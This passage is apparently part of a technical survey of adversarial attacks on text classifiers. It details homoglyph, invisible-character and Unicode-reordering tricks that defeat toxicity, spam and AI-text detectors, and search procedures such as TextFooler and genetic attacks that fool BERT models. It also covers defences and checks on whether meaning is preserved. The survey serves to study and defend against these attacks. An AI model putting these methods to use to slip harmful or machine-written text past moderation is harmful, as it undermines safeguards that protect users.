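They then tested the recogniser with BERT as the sentiment classifier. The attacker could make one edit per sentence, and only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters. When the attacker could choose any swap, deletion, addition or keyboard slip, accuracy fell from 90.3 to 45.8 percent, and the recogniser brought it back to 75 percent. When the attacker could only swap letters, accuracy was 64.1 percent without a defence, 69.2 percent with adversarial training and 88.3 percent with the recogniser.

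A recogniser that makes more errors can still be the better defence. Pruthi and colleagues also measure a recogniser's sensitivity, which is the number of distinct classifier inputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspelled versions tried, averaged over sentences. If 100 misspelled versions of a sentence produce only eight distinct inputs after recognition, the sensitivity is 0.08, and the attacker has eight chances instead of 100. Replacing every unrecognised word with "a" gives a slightly higher error rate than leaving the word alone (10.6 percent against 10.2), but it stops the attacker from passing arbitrary strings to the classifier.

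### Changes that readers cannot see

A computer stores each character as a number called a code point. Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, had 143,859 characters in 2021. Some look the same on a screen, and some do not appear at all. An attacker can therefore change the stored text without changing how it looks. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) showed that replacing characters with visually similar ones substantially reduced the performance of language models but had little or no effect on people. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four types of attack that are almost or entirely invisible.

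| Type | What the attacker does | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike (homoglyph) | Replaces a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same | A rare token or "unknown" |
| Invisible character | Inserts a character with no width, such as a zero-width space | Extra "unknown" tokens, sometimes with the word cut in two |
| Reordering | Stores letters in the wrong order and adds codes that display them in the right one | The letters in the wrong order, plus the codes |
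| Deletion | Adds a letter followed by a backspace code | The extra letter and the code |

Reordering uses codes meant for mixing right-to-left scripts such as Arabic with left-to-right ones. In one example, a bank instruction displays the account number 1234 but stores 4321, and a translation model returned 4321. Deletion is harder to use in practice because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to send the stored characters to the classifier directly.

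Boucher and colleagues searched for edits using differential evolution, without ranking words first. The search kept 32 candidate sets of edits and recombined them for up to ten rounds, which took a few hundred queries per text. They allowed one to five edits.

Lookalikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's openly available toxicity classifier by up to 75 percent on 250 toxic sentences. The toxicity score of one insult fell from 96.8 to 8.2 percent, although the text looked exactly the same. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the tokeniser ignored them. The researchers also attacked Perspective with 50 sentences, and translation services from Google and Microsoft with 20 each. Every system in the study was vulnerable to at least three of the four types of attack.

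The attack also worked when the attacker could see only the predicted label. In a targeted attack on a three-label task, up to 79.6 percent of attempts succeeded with this access, compared with up to 80.0 percent when the attacker could see scores. About a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any edit, because the attacker aimed for each label in turn, including the correct one.

Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, tested zero-width characters on 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft without querying them to plan the attack. They used a free sentiment tool on their own computer to find the negative words in 1,094 hateful tweets, then inserted either one invisible character in the middle of each negative word or one between every pair of letters. The attack affected 11 services, eight of them strongly. The table gives the median scores for the six services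 that rate toxicity or sentiment.

| Service and score | Unaltered | One per word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxic | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator, offensive | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend, negative | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Natural Language, negative | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Watson, negative | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics, negative | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

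Perspective's median score for the altered tweets stayed well above the common threshold of 0.7, so a site using that threshold would still have caught at least half of them. The sentiment services from Google, IBM and Microsoft did much worse.

Pajola and Conti's tests on local models suggest why the services differed. Inserting zero-width characters into negative tweets raised the share that word-level networks labelled positive from about 7 to 37 percent. For a character-level network that mapped unfamiliar characters to "unknown", the share rose from 8 to as much as 21 percent. A character-level network that discarded unfamiliar characters was unaffected, and Amazon's service may have discarded them too.

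In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three spam-filtering apps, commercial spam-detection services and openly available models, and found all of them still vulnerable to these attacks. They tested the apps by sending text messages from a newly registered SIM card to phones running them. They used only edits that survived real delivery, so the results don't depend on odd characters that the phone network would have removed.

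*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested lookalikes on a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Replacing 5 percent of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13 percent of texts evade detection. Replacing 20 percent, or 60 characters, let 41 percent evade it, and further replacements did not raise that share. The detector still caught most of the texts, so lookalikes do not reliably evade every subword model.

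### Cleaning up the characters

Unicode normalisation, the obvious remedy, solves only part of the problem. Its four standard procedures combine or split characters that Unicode defines as equivalent (*Data interference*, 2025). For example, "é" can be one code point or an "e" followed by an accent, and normalisation makes the two versions match. But it leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because Unicode does not define it as equivalent to the Latin letter it resembles. It also leaves zero-width spaces in place.

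A service therefore needs a separate fix for each type of attack. Removing zero-width characters is simple, and in Pajola and Conti's test on the free sentiment tool it restored the original distribution of scores. They add that a provider can detect an attack by classifying both the raw and the cleaned text and comparing the results. But some applications can't remove these characters, because Persian, for instance, uses one of them in ordinary spelling. For reordering and deletion attacks, Boucher and colleagues recommend applying the display codes before classification, so that the model receives the text as a reader sees it.

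Lookalikes are the hardest to handle. A provider can map each unusual character to its common counterpart, and the Unicode Consortium publishes lists of easily confused characters, but Boucher and colleagues call a complete mapping a daunting task. They also tried a general solution that turns the text into an image and reads it back with optical character recognition. On a translation model, this stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most lookalike attacks. It also reduced translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2 percent, because the recognition software made mistakes.

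These characters are easier for a defender to flag than typos. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) distinguishes "human-like" attacks, such as misspellings, from "non-human-like" ones, such as lookalikes. People often misspell words, but hardly anyone accidentally types a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. A filter can therefore treat such a word as suspicious even if it cannot recover the intended word.

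Training on misspelled examples does not replace this kind of cleaning. Salman and colleagues found that adversarial training protected spam filters almost completely against new edits of the same kind as those in the training data, but gave much less protection against lookalike characters when the training data contained none.

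## Replacing words with near-synonyms

A near-synonym has correct spelling and ordinary characters, so neither a spelling corrector nor a character filter will catch it. The attacker needs a set of substitutes for each word and a method of searching their combinations. New attacks often change both at once, and Yoo and colleagues argued in 2020 that this makes it impossible to tell which change raised the success rate. Their benchmark therefore compared search methods using identical sets of substitutes.

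### Neighbours in a vector space

The attacker can look up a word's vector and take the words whose vectors are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. In ordinary vector sets such as GloVe, the neighbours can include opposites that appear in the same contexts, such as "better" for "worst".

Counter-fitting, a method from 2016, fixes much of this. It starts with trained word vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms, then moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors to attack an LSTM that classified film reviews. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", and "kids" became "youngsters". These and a few similar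 changes moved the prediction from negative with 78 percent confidence to positive with 60 percent.

Counter-fitted vectors still give each word a single position, regardless of its meaning in a particular sentence. For example, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Names can also be replaced incorrectly. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) found attacks that replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities, which appear in similar contexts but are different places.

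### Dictionaries

People compiled WordNet's synonym lists, so it avoids antonyms, but it offers few substitutes and often none for names. HowNet labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) let one word replace another if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. They compared the sources on short film reviews, using the same greedy search against BERT for each.

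| Source | Substitutes per word | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vector neighbours, filtered by a language model | 3.3 | 56.2% |
| WordNet | 3.1 | 64.6% |
| HowNet | 11.0 | 74.8% |

HowNet offers more substitutes than WordNet partly because its standard for similar meaning is looser. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet had no synonym, while HowNet offered "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "ham" and dozens of others. Most of these fit the sentence but change its meaning, which matters little for sentiment classification but is a serious problem for fact-checking.

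An attacker can also get more substitutes from word vectors by accepting more distant neighbours. When Zang, Qi and colleagues relaxed the limits on a vector-based attack, its success rate against an LSTM rose from 67.7 to 90.3 percent, but human readers gave the original label to fewer of the successful texts (59.5 percent, down from 65.5).

### Words that a language model predicts

BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. It can therefore rank its whole vocabulary by how well each entry fits a given place in a sentence, and an attacker can run it locally without querying the target.

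*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to generate substitutes for a word while leaving the original word visible. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving "cat" in the sentence tends to keep the predictions closer to its meaning. A single pass through BERT gives the K most likely words for every position in the text. If BERT splits a word into t pieces, there are K^t combinations of predicted pieces, and the attack keeps the K that BERT scores as most natural.

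A word that fits the context may not have a similar meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "The film was ___". For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, but Li, Ma and colleagues concede that antonyms and unrelated words sometimes remain. In one of their examples, changing "story" to "plot" was enough to get a long negative review classified as positive, and hardly any reader would object to the substitution. But in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", which is a different claim.

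*BAE* (2020), an attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. It can also insert a new word beside the original. Hiding the word gives BERT less information about what the writer meant. In tests by Singh and colleagues, BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in a description of a piece of filmmaking, and "tears" with "greed".

CLARE, another attack from 2020, uses RoBERTa to fill the gaps. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one, so the altered text may be longer or shorter than the original. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, compared CLARE with earlier attacks on BERT classifiers.

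| Attack | Success, Yelp reviews | Words changed | Success, AG news | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 63.4% | 7.9% |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 79.1% | 6.1% |

Both attacks based on language models changed far fewer words than TextFooler. The success rates in this table can be compared only with each other, because BERT-Attack's own paper implies a rate of about 95 percent on Yelp, rather than the 72 percent shown here.

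### TextFooler's replacement step

TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors and a series of filters. Once it has ranked the words by importance, it takes the highest-ranked one and proceeds as follows:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose vectors are closest to the original word's, with a cosine above 0.7.
2. It keeps those that a tagging program assigns the same part of speech, such as adjective or adverb.
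3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, to measure how similar the texts are. It drops any candidate whose similarity falls below ε, which Maheshwary and colleagues list as 0.84.
4. It sends each surviving version to the target and records the label and the confidence.
5. If any version changes the label, it picks the one most similar to the original text and stops.
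6. If none does, it keeps the version that lowers the confidence in the correct label most, and moves on to the next word. If no version lowers the confidence, the word stays as it was. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

The choice is greedy because TextFooler takes the best option for each word in turn and never goes back to change it.

The paper describes step 3 inconsistently. In its prose, the filter compares each version with the original text, but in its pseudocode, the filter compares each version with the current text, which may already contain several edits. Under the pseudocode's rule, each edit could pass the filter even if the edits together made the text very different from the original.

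The invented review "Slow plot but truly wonderful acting" shows how the filters and the stopping rule work. The confidences for substitutes already tried in the ranking section are unchanged, and the other numbers are also invented.

| Word | Candidate | Word cosine | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | marvellous | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.81 | Not chosen |
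| wonderful | remarkable | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | Not chosen |
| wonderful | wondrous | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.58 | Kept |
| wonderful | wonderfully | 0.74 | – | – | Dropped: adverb |
| wonderful | heavenly | 0.71 | 0.80 | – | Dropped: too dissimilar |
| truly | really | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.56 | Not chosen |
| truly | genuinely | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.47 | Kept: label changes |
| truly | honestly | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.41 | Not chosen |

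As in the ranking section, "wondrous" replaces "wonderful". For "truly", both "genuinely" and "honestly" change the classifier's label to negative. "Honestly" lowers the confidence further, but TextFooler now chooses by similarity and picks "genuinely", which again gives "Slow plot but genuinely wondrous acting". Testing "honestly" raises the total from 12 queries to 13. The two dropped candidates needed no queries, because the filters run on the attacker's computer.

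### What TextFooler did to BERT

When Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in 2019, BERT was among the strongest text classifiers available. They attacked BERT models trained for five tasks, using 1,000 texts for each task.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
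| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake (real or fake news) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

These figures correspond to success rates of 85 percent on IMDB and 93 percent on Yelp. In a review of average length, the attack changed about 13 words on IMDB and 21 on Yelp. Older networks were even less robust; on IMDB, a word-level CNN fell to zero accuracy with 3.5 percent of words changed. On the fake-news task, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real.

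Without its sentence-similarity filter, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.2 percent, with fewer edits (4.0 percent of words) and fewer queries (884) than with the filter. It tested more candidates for each word on the target model, but needed fewer queries overall because the label changed sooner. The filter did remove some very poor substitutes. In "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the filter was on and with "mise" when it was off.

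BERT-Attack improved on these results the following year. It reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4 percent while changing 4.4 percent of words and using 454 queries. It took 16 seconds per review, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

### Genetic algorithms

A greedy attack can get stuck when the best first edit leads nowhere. A genetic algorithm avoids committing to one path by keeping many altered versions of the text and combining them. Alzantot and colleagues' version starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one altered word, and runs for up to 20 generations:

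1. It queries the target with every version. A version's fitness is the target's confidence in the wrong label that the attacker wants.
2. If the fittest version already gets that label, the attack stops. Otherwise this version passes unchanged into the next generation.
3. To make each of the other 59 versions, it picks two parents, favouring fitter ones, and takes every word at random from one parent or the other.
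4. It then alters one more word in each new version. It finds up to eight vector neighbours for the word, keeps the four that a language model rates as fitting best, and uses the one that most raises the target's confidence in the wrong label.

The genetic algorithm fooled the LSTM on 97 percent of IMDB reviews, changing 14.7 percent of words on average. Repeating step 4 on a single copy of the text succeeded on only 52 percent. That comparison exaggerates the genetic algorithm's advantage, because the single-copy attack picked words at random instead of ranking them by importance.

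Yoo and colleagues made a stricter comparison by testing the genetic algorithm against beam search. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than a beam of eight versions in only one of 15 experiments, and it used more queries in 11 of them.

### Particle swarms and beam search

Zang, Qi and colleagues adapted particle swarm optimisation to text. Each of 60 "particles" is a version of the text, and the algorithm records the best version found by each particle and by the whole swarm. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the swarm's. Early rounds favour the particle's own best, which broadens the search, and later rounds favour the swarm's best, which narrows it.

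Each particle may then receive a random new substitution, with probability

P = max(0, 1 − 2 · changed words / total words)

A particle's chance of another random edit is 80 percent when a tenth of its words have been changed and falls to zero when half have, which discourages excessive rewriting.

Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT with HowNet substitutes show how well each search method works and how much computation it requires. In the second column, W is the number of words, T the number of substitutes per word, p the population size and g the number of generations.

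| Search method | Queries grow with | MR success | MR queries | Yelp success | Yelp queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | W · T | 53.6% | 59 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, all words rechecked after each edit | W² · T | 78.6% | 214 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, eight versions | 8 · W² · T | 81.2% | 632 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | g · p · T | 80.0% | 1,670 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
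| Particle swarm | g · p · W · T | 82.4% | 2,039 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

On MR's single sentences, rechecking every word is worthwhile because it raises the success rate by 25 percentage points for about 155 extra queries. On the longer Yelp reviews, a ranked greedy attack succeeds on 92 percent of texts, and particle swarm search adds less than five percentage points while needing 171 times as many queries. Across the whole benchmark, particle swarm search used about six times as many queries as beam search with a width of eight, for a success rate only 1.2 percent higher on average.

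Maheshwary and colleagues compared the particle swarm with their own attack, which is designed to use fewer queries, on IMDB reviews, using the same HowNet substitutes and BERT as the target. The swarm succeeded on 99.0 percent of reviews with 81,351 queries per review, and their attack succeeded on 97.4 percent with 737. At Perspective's standard limit of one query per second, the swarm would need almost 23 hours per review and their attack about 12 minutes. Searches that need many queries are more practical on a local model, where computing time is the only limit.

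Success also depends on what the search tries to minimise. With three or more labels, the version with the lowest confidence in the correct label is not always the closest to being misclassified. Suppose one version of a news story gets 0.45 for business, the correct label, 0.43 for science and 0.12 for sport, while another gets 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. An ordinary search prefers the second version, although the first needs only a slight push to become science. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore minimise the gap between the correct label and its strongest rival:

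gap(x') = F_y(x') − max F_z(x'), over all labels z ≠ y

They combined this measure with CLARE's three edits and a beam search that kept ten versions of the text. On AG news, replacing the plain confidence with the gap raised the success rate from 72.1 to 87.7 percent. Keeping ten versions instead of one raised the rate by up to 17.6 percentage points on the same dataset. However, the search takes many queries. A 130-word review has 390 places to replace, insert or merge, so testing ten words in each would take 3,900 queries in the first round alone.

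### Evolutionary search in 2026

GAversary, a genetic attack that Singh and colleagues published in June 2026, changes how the algorithm proposes new words. It hides a word, uses up to four words on each side to estimate the vector that would fit the gap, and collects the words closest to that vector. It then picks the one that moves the target's prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

They compared it with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks words by gradient and takes substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors. The table gives the results for BERT on MR, where accuracy was 84.2 percent before the attack.

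| Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 400 seconds |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 1,484 seconds |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 1,547 seconds |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most, but it used about twice as many queries as BAE and changed about 1.5 times as many words. It took only 4 percent longer to run, probably because BAE runs a language model to find substitutes. On AG News, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 73.2 percent, so the attack failed on most of the news stories. Some of its edits were also ungrammatical, such as "over per screen" for "over the screen".

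These results do not establish that evolutionary search now outperforms the simpler methods. The study did not test TextFooler, beam search or a particle swarm, and its targets were a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, the same kinds of model that Jin and colleagues attacked in 2019. In that earlier work, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5 percent with fewer changed words and 166 queries, although the two studies used separately trained copies of BERT. GAversary also has no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity filter, so some of its lead over BAE and A2T may come from looser rules for acceptable substitutes.

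## Checking that the meaning survives

An attack may generate thousands of altered texts in one search, too many for people to read, so it uses automatic measures to reject those that have changed too much. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), early attacks limited only visible changes, such as the number of edited characters, while later ones try to measure the change in meaning.

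*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four requirements an attacker might impose on the altered text: it should keep the original meaning, add no grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original and look unmodified to a reader. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" fails to keep the meaning, and replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" makes the line look modified.

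### Counting the changes

The simplest measures count edits. Edit distance is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changes. Jaccard overlap divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

J(x, x') = |W(x) ∩ W(x')| / |W(x) ∪ W(x')|, where W(x) is the set of words in x

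None of these measures depends on what the words mean. In "This movie is so good", replacing "good" with "great" takes four character edits and replacing it with "bad" takes three, so by edit distance the version that reverses the meaning is closer to the original. The other two measures give both versions the same scores, a perturbation rate of 20 percent and a Jaccard overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Edit distance is more useful for misspellings, where fewer edits usually leave a word easier to recognise.

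Changing only a small share of a text's words does not guarantee that readers will still give it its original label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a survey of 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The share of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label, although they found texts with more changes less clear and more suspicious.

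### Checking each substitute

A word-vector filter accepts a substitute only if the cosine between its vector and the original word's vector meets a threshold. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used counter-fitted vectors to test how well this cosine separates valid synonyms from other words. They counted a synonym as valid only if it matched the word's sense in the sentence. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, the cosine scored 0.98 against antonyms, which counter-fitting pushes apart. It scored only 0.63 against synonyms of a different sense, and 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove valid synonyms before ungrammatical word forms.

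Wrong senses are common when an attack takes its substitutes from a dictionary. In "I highly recommend it", WordNet's synonyms for "recommend" include "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which belongs to another sense. PWWS uses all of a word's synonyms without filtering them. Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news stories, and found that 20.2 percent were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4 percent in the wrong one. In one story, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". The figures are approximate because software estimated the sense of each word.

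A part-of-speech filter lets antonyms through, because they are usually the same part of speech as the original word. It can also fail at its main purpose, protecting the grammar. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb.

A fluency filter uses a language model to check how probable a substitute is in its context. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, used GPT-2 and rejected any word whose log-probability was more than 2 below the original word's. With natural logarithms, a substitute must be at least about one-seventh as probable as the word it replaces. The filter still accepted the change from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down".

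Grammar checkers catch some of the remaining errors. Morris and colleagues ran altered reviews through the free checker LanguageTool, which found more errors than in the originals in 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm. Across 3,115 reviews, plural words after "a" or "an", as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. But LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms. When Chiang and Lee corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per story in 1,039 news stories, it reported only 0.97 errors per story.

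### Comparing whole sentences

If a sentence encoder gives the original text the vector u and the altered text the vector v, their similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. TextFooler and many later attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) for this step.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, show how badly the score can mislead. USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty", which at least keeps the praise, gives 0.89. Both versions would pass TextFooler's threshold, a cosine of 0.878. (The threshold of 0.84 given in the previous section is the same limit on a different scale, 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the vectors. Hauser, Meng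 and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give the conversion.)

Herel and colleagues argue that USE, like ordinary word vectors, represents opposites as similar because it was trained partly to predict text from the surrounding text.

Another reason is that most of the sentence stays the same. Imagine a much simpler encoder that adds up the vectors of the words. Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and that different words' vectors are at right angles, except that the replaced word and its substitute have a cosine of c. For a text of n words with one replacement, the similarity is

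(n − 1 + c) / n

For a five-word text with c = 0.5, the similarity is 0.90. Even if the vectors for "good" and "bad" pointed in opposite directions (c = −1), the similarity would be 0.60 for a five-word text and 0.95 for a 40-word one.

USE is more complex than this, but Chiang and Lee found a similar pattern. After they replaced up to ten words in a news story with random common words, its similarity to the original was still roughly 0.80 or higher. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. To reduce the effect of length, TextFooler compares only the 15 words centred on each replacement. Chiang and Lee used the same window in this test.

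### What TextFooler's sentence filter achieved

Jin and colleagues measured the filter's effect by removing it. Without it, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR, the short film reviews, fell from 11.5 to 6.2 percent, and the average similarity between original and altered texts fell from 0.65 to 0.58. On SNLI's eight-word sentences, the similarity hardly changed, from 0.45 to 0.44. The filter blocked some attacks, but the similarity figures are weak evidence that it preserved meaning, because USE produced both those figures and the filter's own scores.

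The average was 0.65 even though every edit had to pass a much higher threshold. A likely explanation is that small losses accumulated, which can happen if the filter follows the paper's pseudocode.

Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 MR sentences altered to fool an LSTM and 100 SNLI sentences altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers completed each task.

| Measure | MR | SNLI |
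|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labels for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning (similar = 1, ambiguous = 0.5, dissimilar = 0) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar of original text, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered text, from 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |

These scores look good, but the sample was small. The MR sentences also had not been altered to fool BERT, and fooling BERT required slightly more changes per sentence.

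### Fitting the thresholds to human judgement

Morris and colleagues got much lower scores by asking a more specific question. They took 100 successful adversarial texts for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each text beside its original, with the changes highlighted. Ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues required. They argue that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

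Some of the altered texts clearly did not keep their original meaning. TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack, although the new label is arguably correct.

Next, Morris and colleagues looked for thresholds that matched human judgement:

1. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and grouped the answers by the cosine between the two words. This led them to a minimum word cosine of 0.90, up from the 0.5 in the version of TextFooler they tested.
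2. With that limit in place, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, using a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. Ten workers rated each of 100 texts per threshold.
3. They chose 0.98, where the average worker agreed that the text kept its meaning.

TFAdjusted uses the same search as TextFooler but adds LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors. The table gives the results against BERT.

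| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word-vector limit accounted for most of the drop. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp to 74.6 percent, compared with 22.9 percent after removing the sentence filter and 5.8 percent after removing the grammar checker.

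Some of the attacks that remained were convincing. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label from negative to positive.

Looser limits also explain why Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic algorithm. On MR, when Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0 percent of texts and TextFooler's search on 91.1 percent. With the stricter limits, the rates were 12.0 and 10.6 percent.

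Hauser and colleagues object that the new thresholds are too strict. Morris and colleagues set each one where people agree on average, so it also rejects the many acceptable substitutes with lower scores. An attacker with a better way to recognise those substitutes could keep more successful attacks. The drop of more than 70 points is therefore specific to these filters, and some of the attacks they removed may have been valid.

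### How many successes survive a human check

Herel and colleagues corrected the success rate afterwards instead of tightening the filters. They asked five people with advanced English to rate, from 1 to 4, whether an altered text kept the original meaning, and counted an average of 2.5 or more as a pass. Their "real" attack success rate is the ordinary rate multiplied by the share of successful texts that pass. For example, TextFooler fooled a RoBERTa classifier on 96.4 percent of short film reviews, but only 43 of the 100 texts checked passed, so the corrected rate is 41.5 percent.

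They also built their own sentence encoder, SPE, which averages vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled text. It gives the "good" and "bad" versions of the film sentence a similarity of only 0.63. The table shows TextFooler's success with each encoder as its sentence filter.

| Dataset | USE, ordinary | USE, corrected | SPE, ordinary | SPE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
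| Hateful tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Short film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

On every dataset, SPE had a slightly lower ordinary success rate but a much higher corrected rate. The gain was largest on Yelp, perhaps because one of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews. The two tweet datasets are a fairer test of how well SPE works on new material, and on them the corrected rate rose by factors of 1.5 and 1.7.

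Hauser and colleagues reached a harsher verdict by judging each replacement separately. Workers rated 100 replacements per attack, shown with the surrounding words, on a seven-point scale. Hauser and colleagues counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree" that it preserves the meaning), and an adversarial text as valid only if all its replacements were. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, the expected share of valid texts is

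p(1) · q + p(2) · q² + p(3) · q³ + …

For TextFooler, the chance q that a single replacement is valid was about 0.24, so a text with three replacements has only a 1.4 percent chance of being valid. Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks were invalid, depending on the attack. The formula raises q to the number of replacements, which assumes that the validity of one replacement does not affect the others.

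Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave the original label to 71.9 percent of altered reviews and 88.8 percent of unaltered ones. The next table shows these results alongside the ratings from Hauser and colleagues.

| Attack | Minimum sentence cosine | Replacements that keep the meaning | Texts that keep their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | None | 13% | 74.8% |
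| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 0.936 | 3% | 55.4% |

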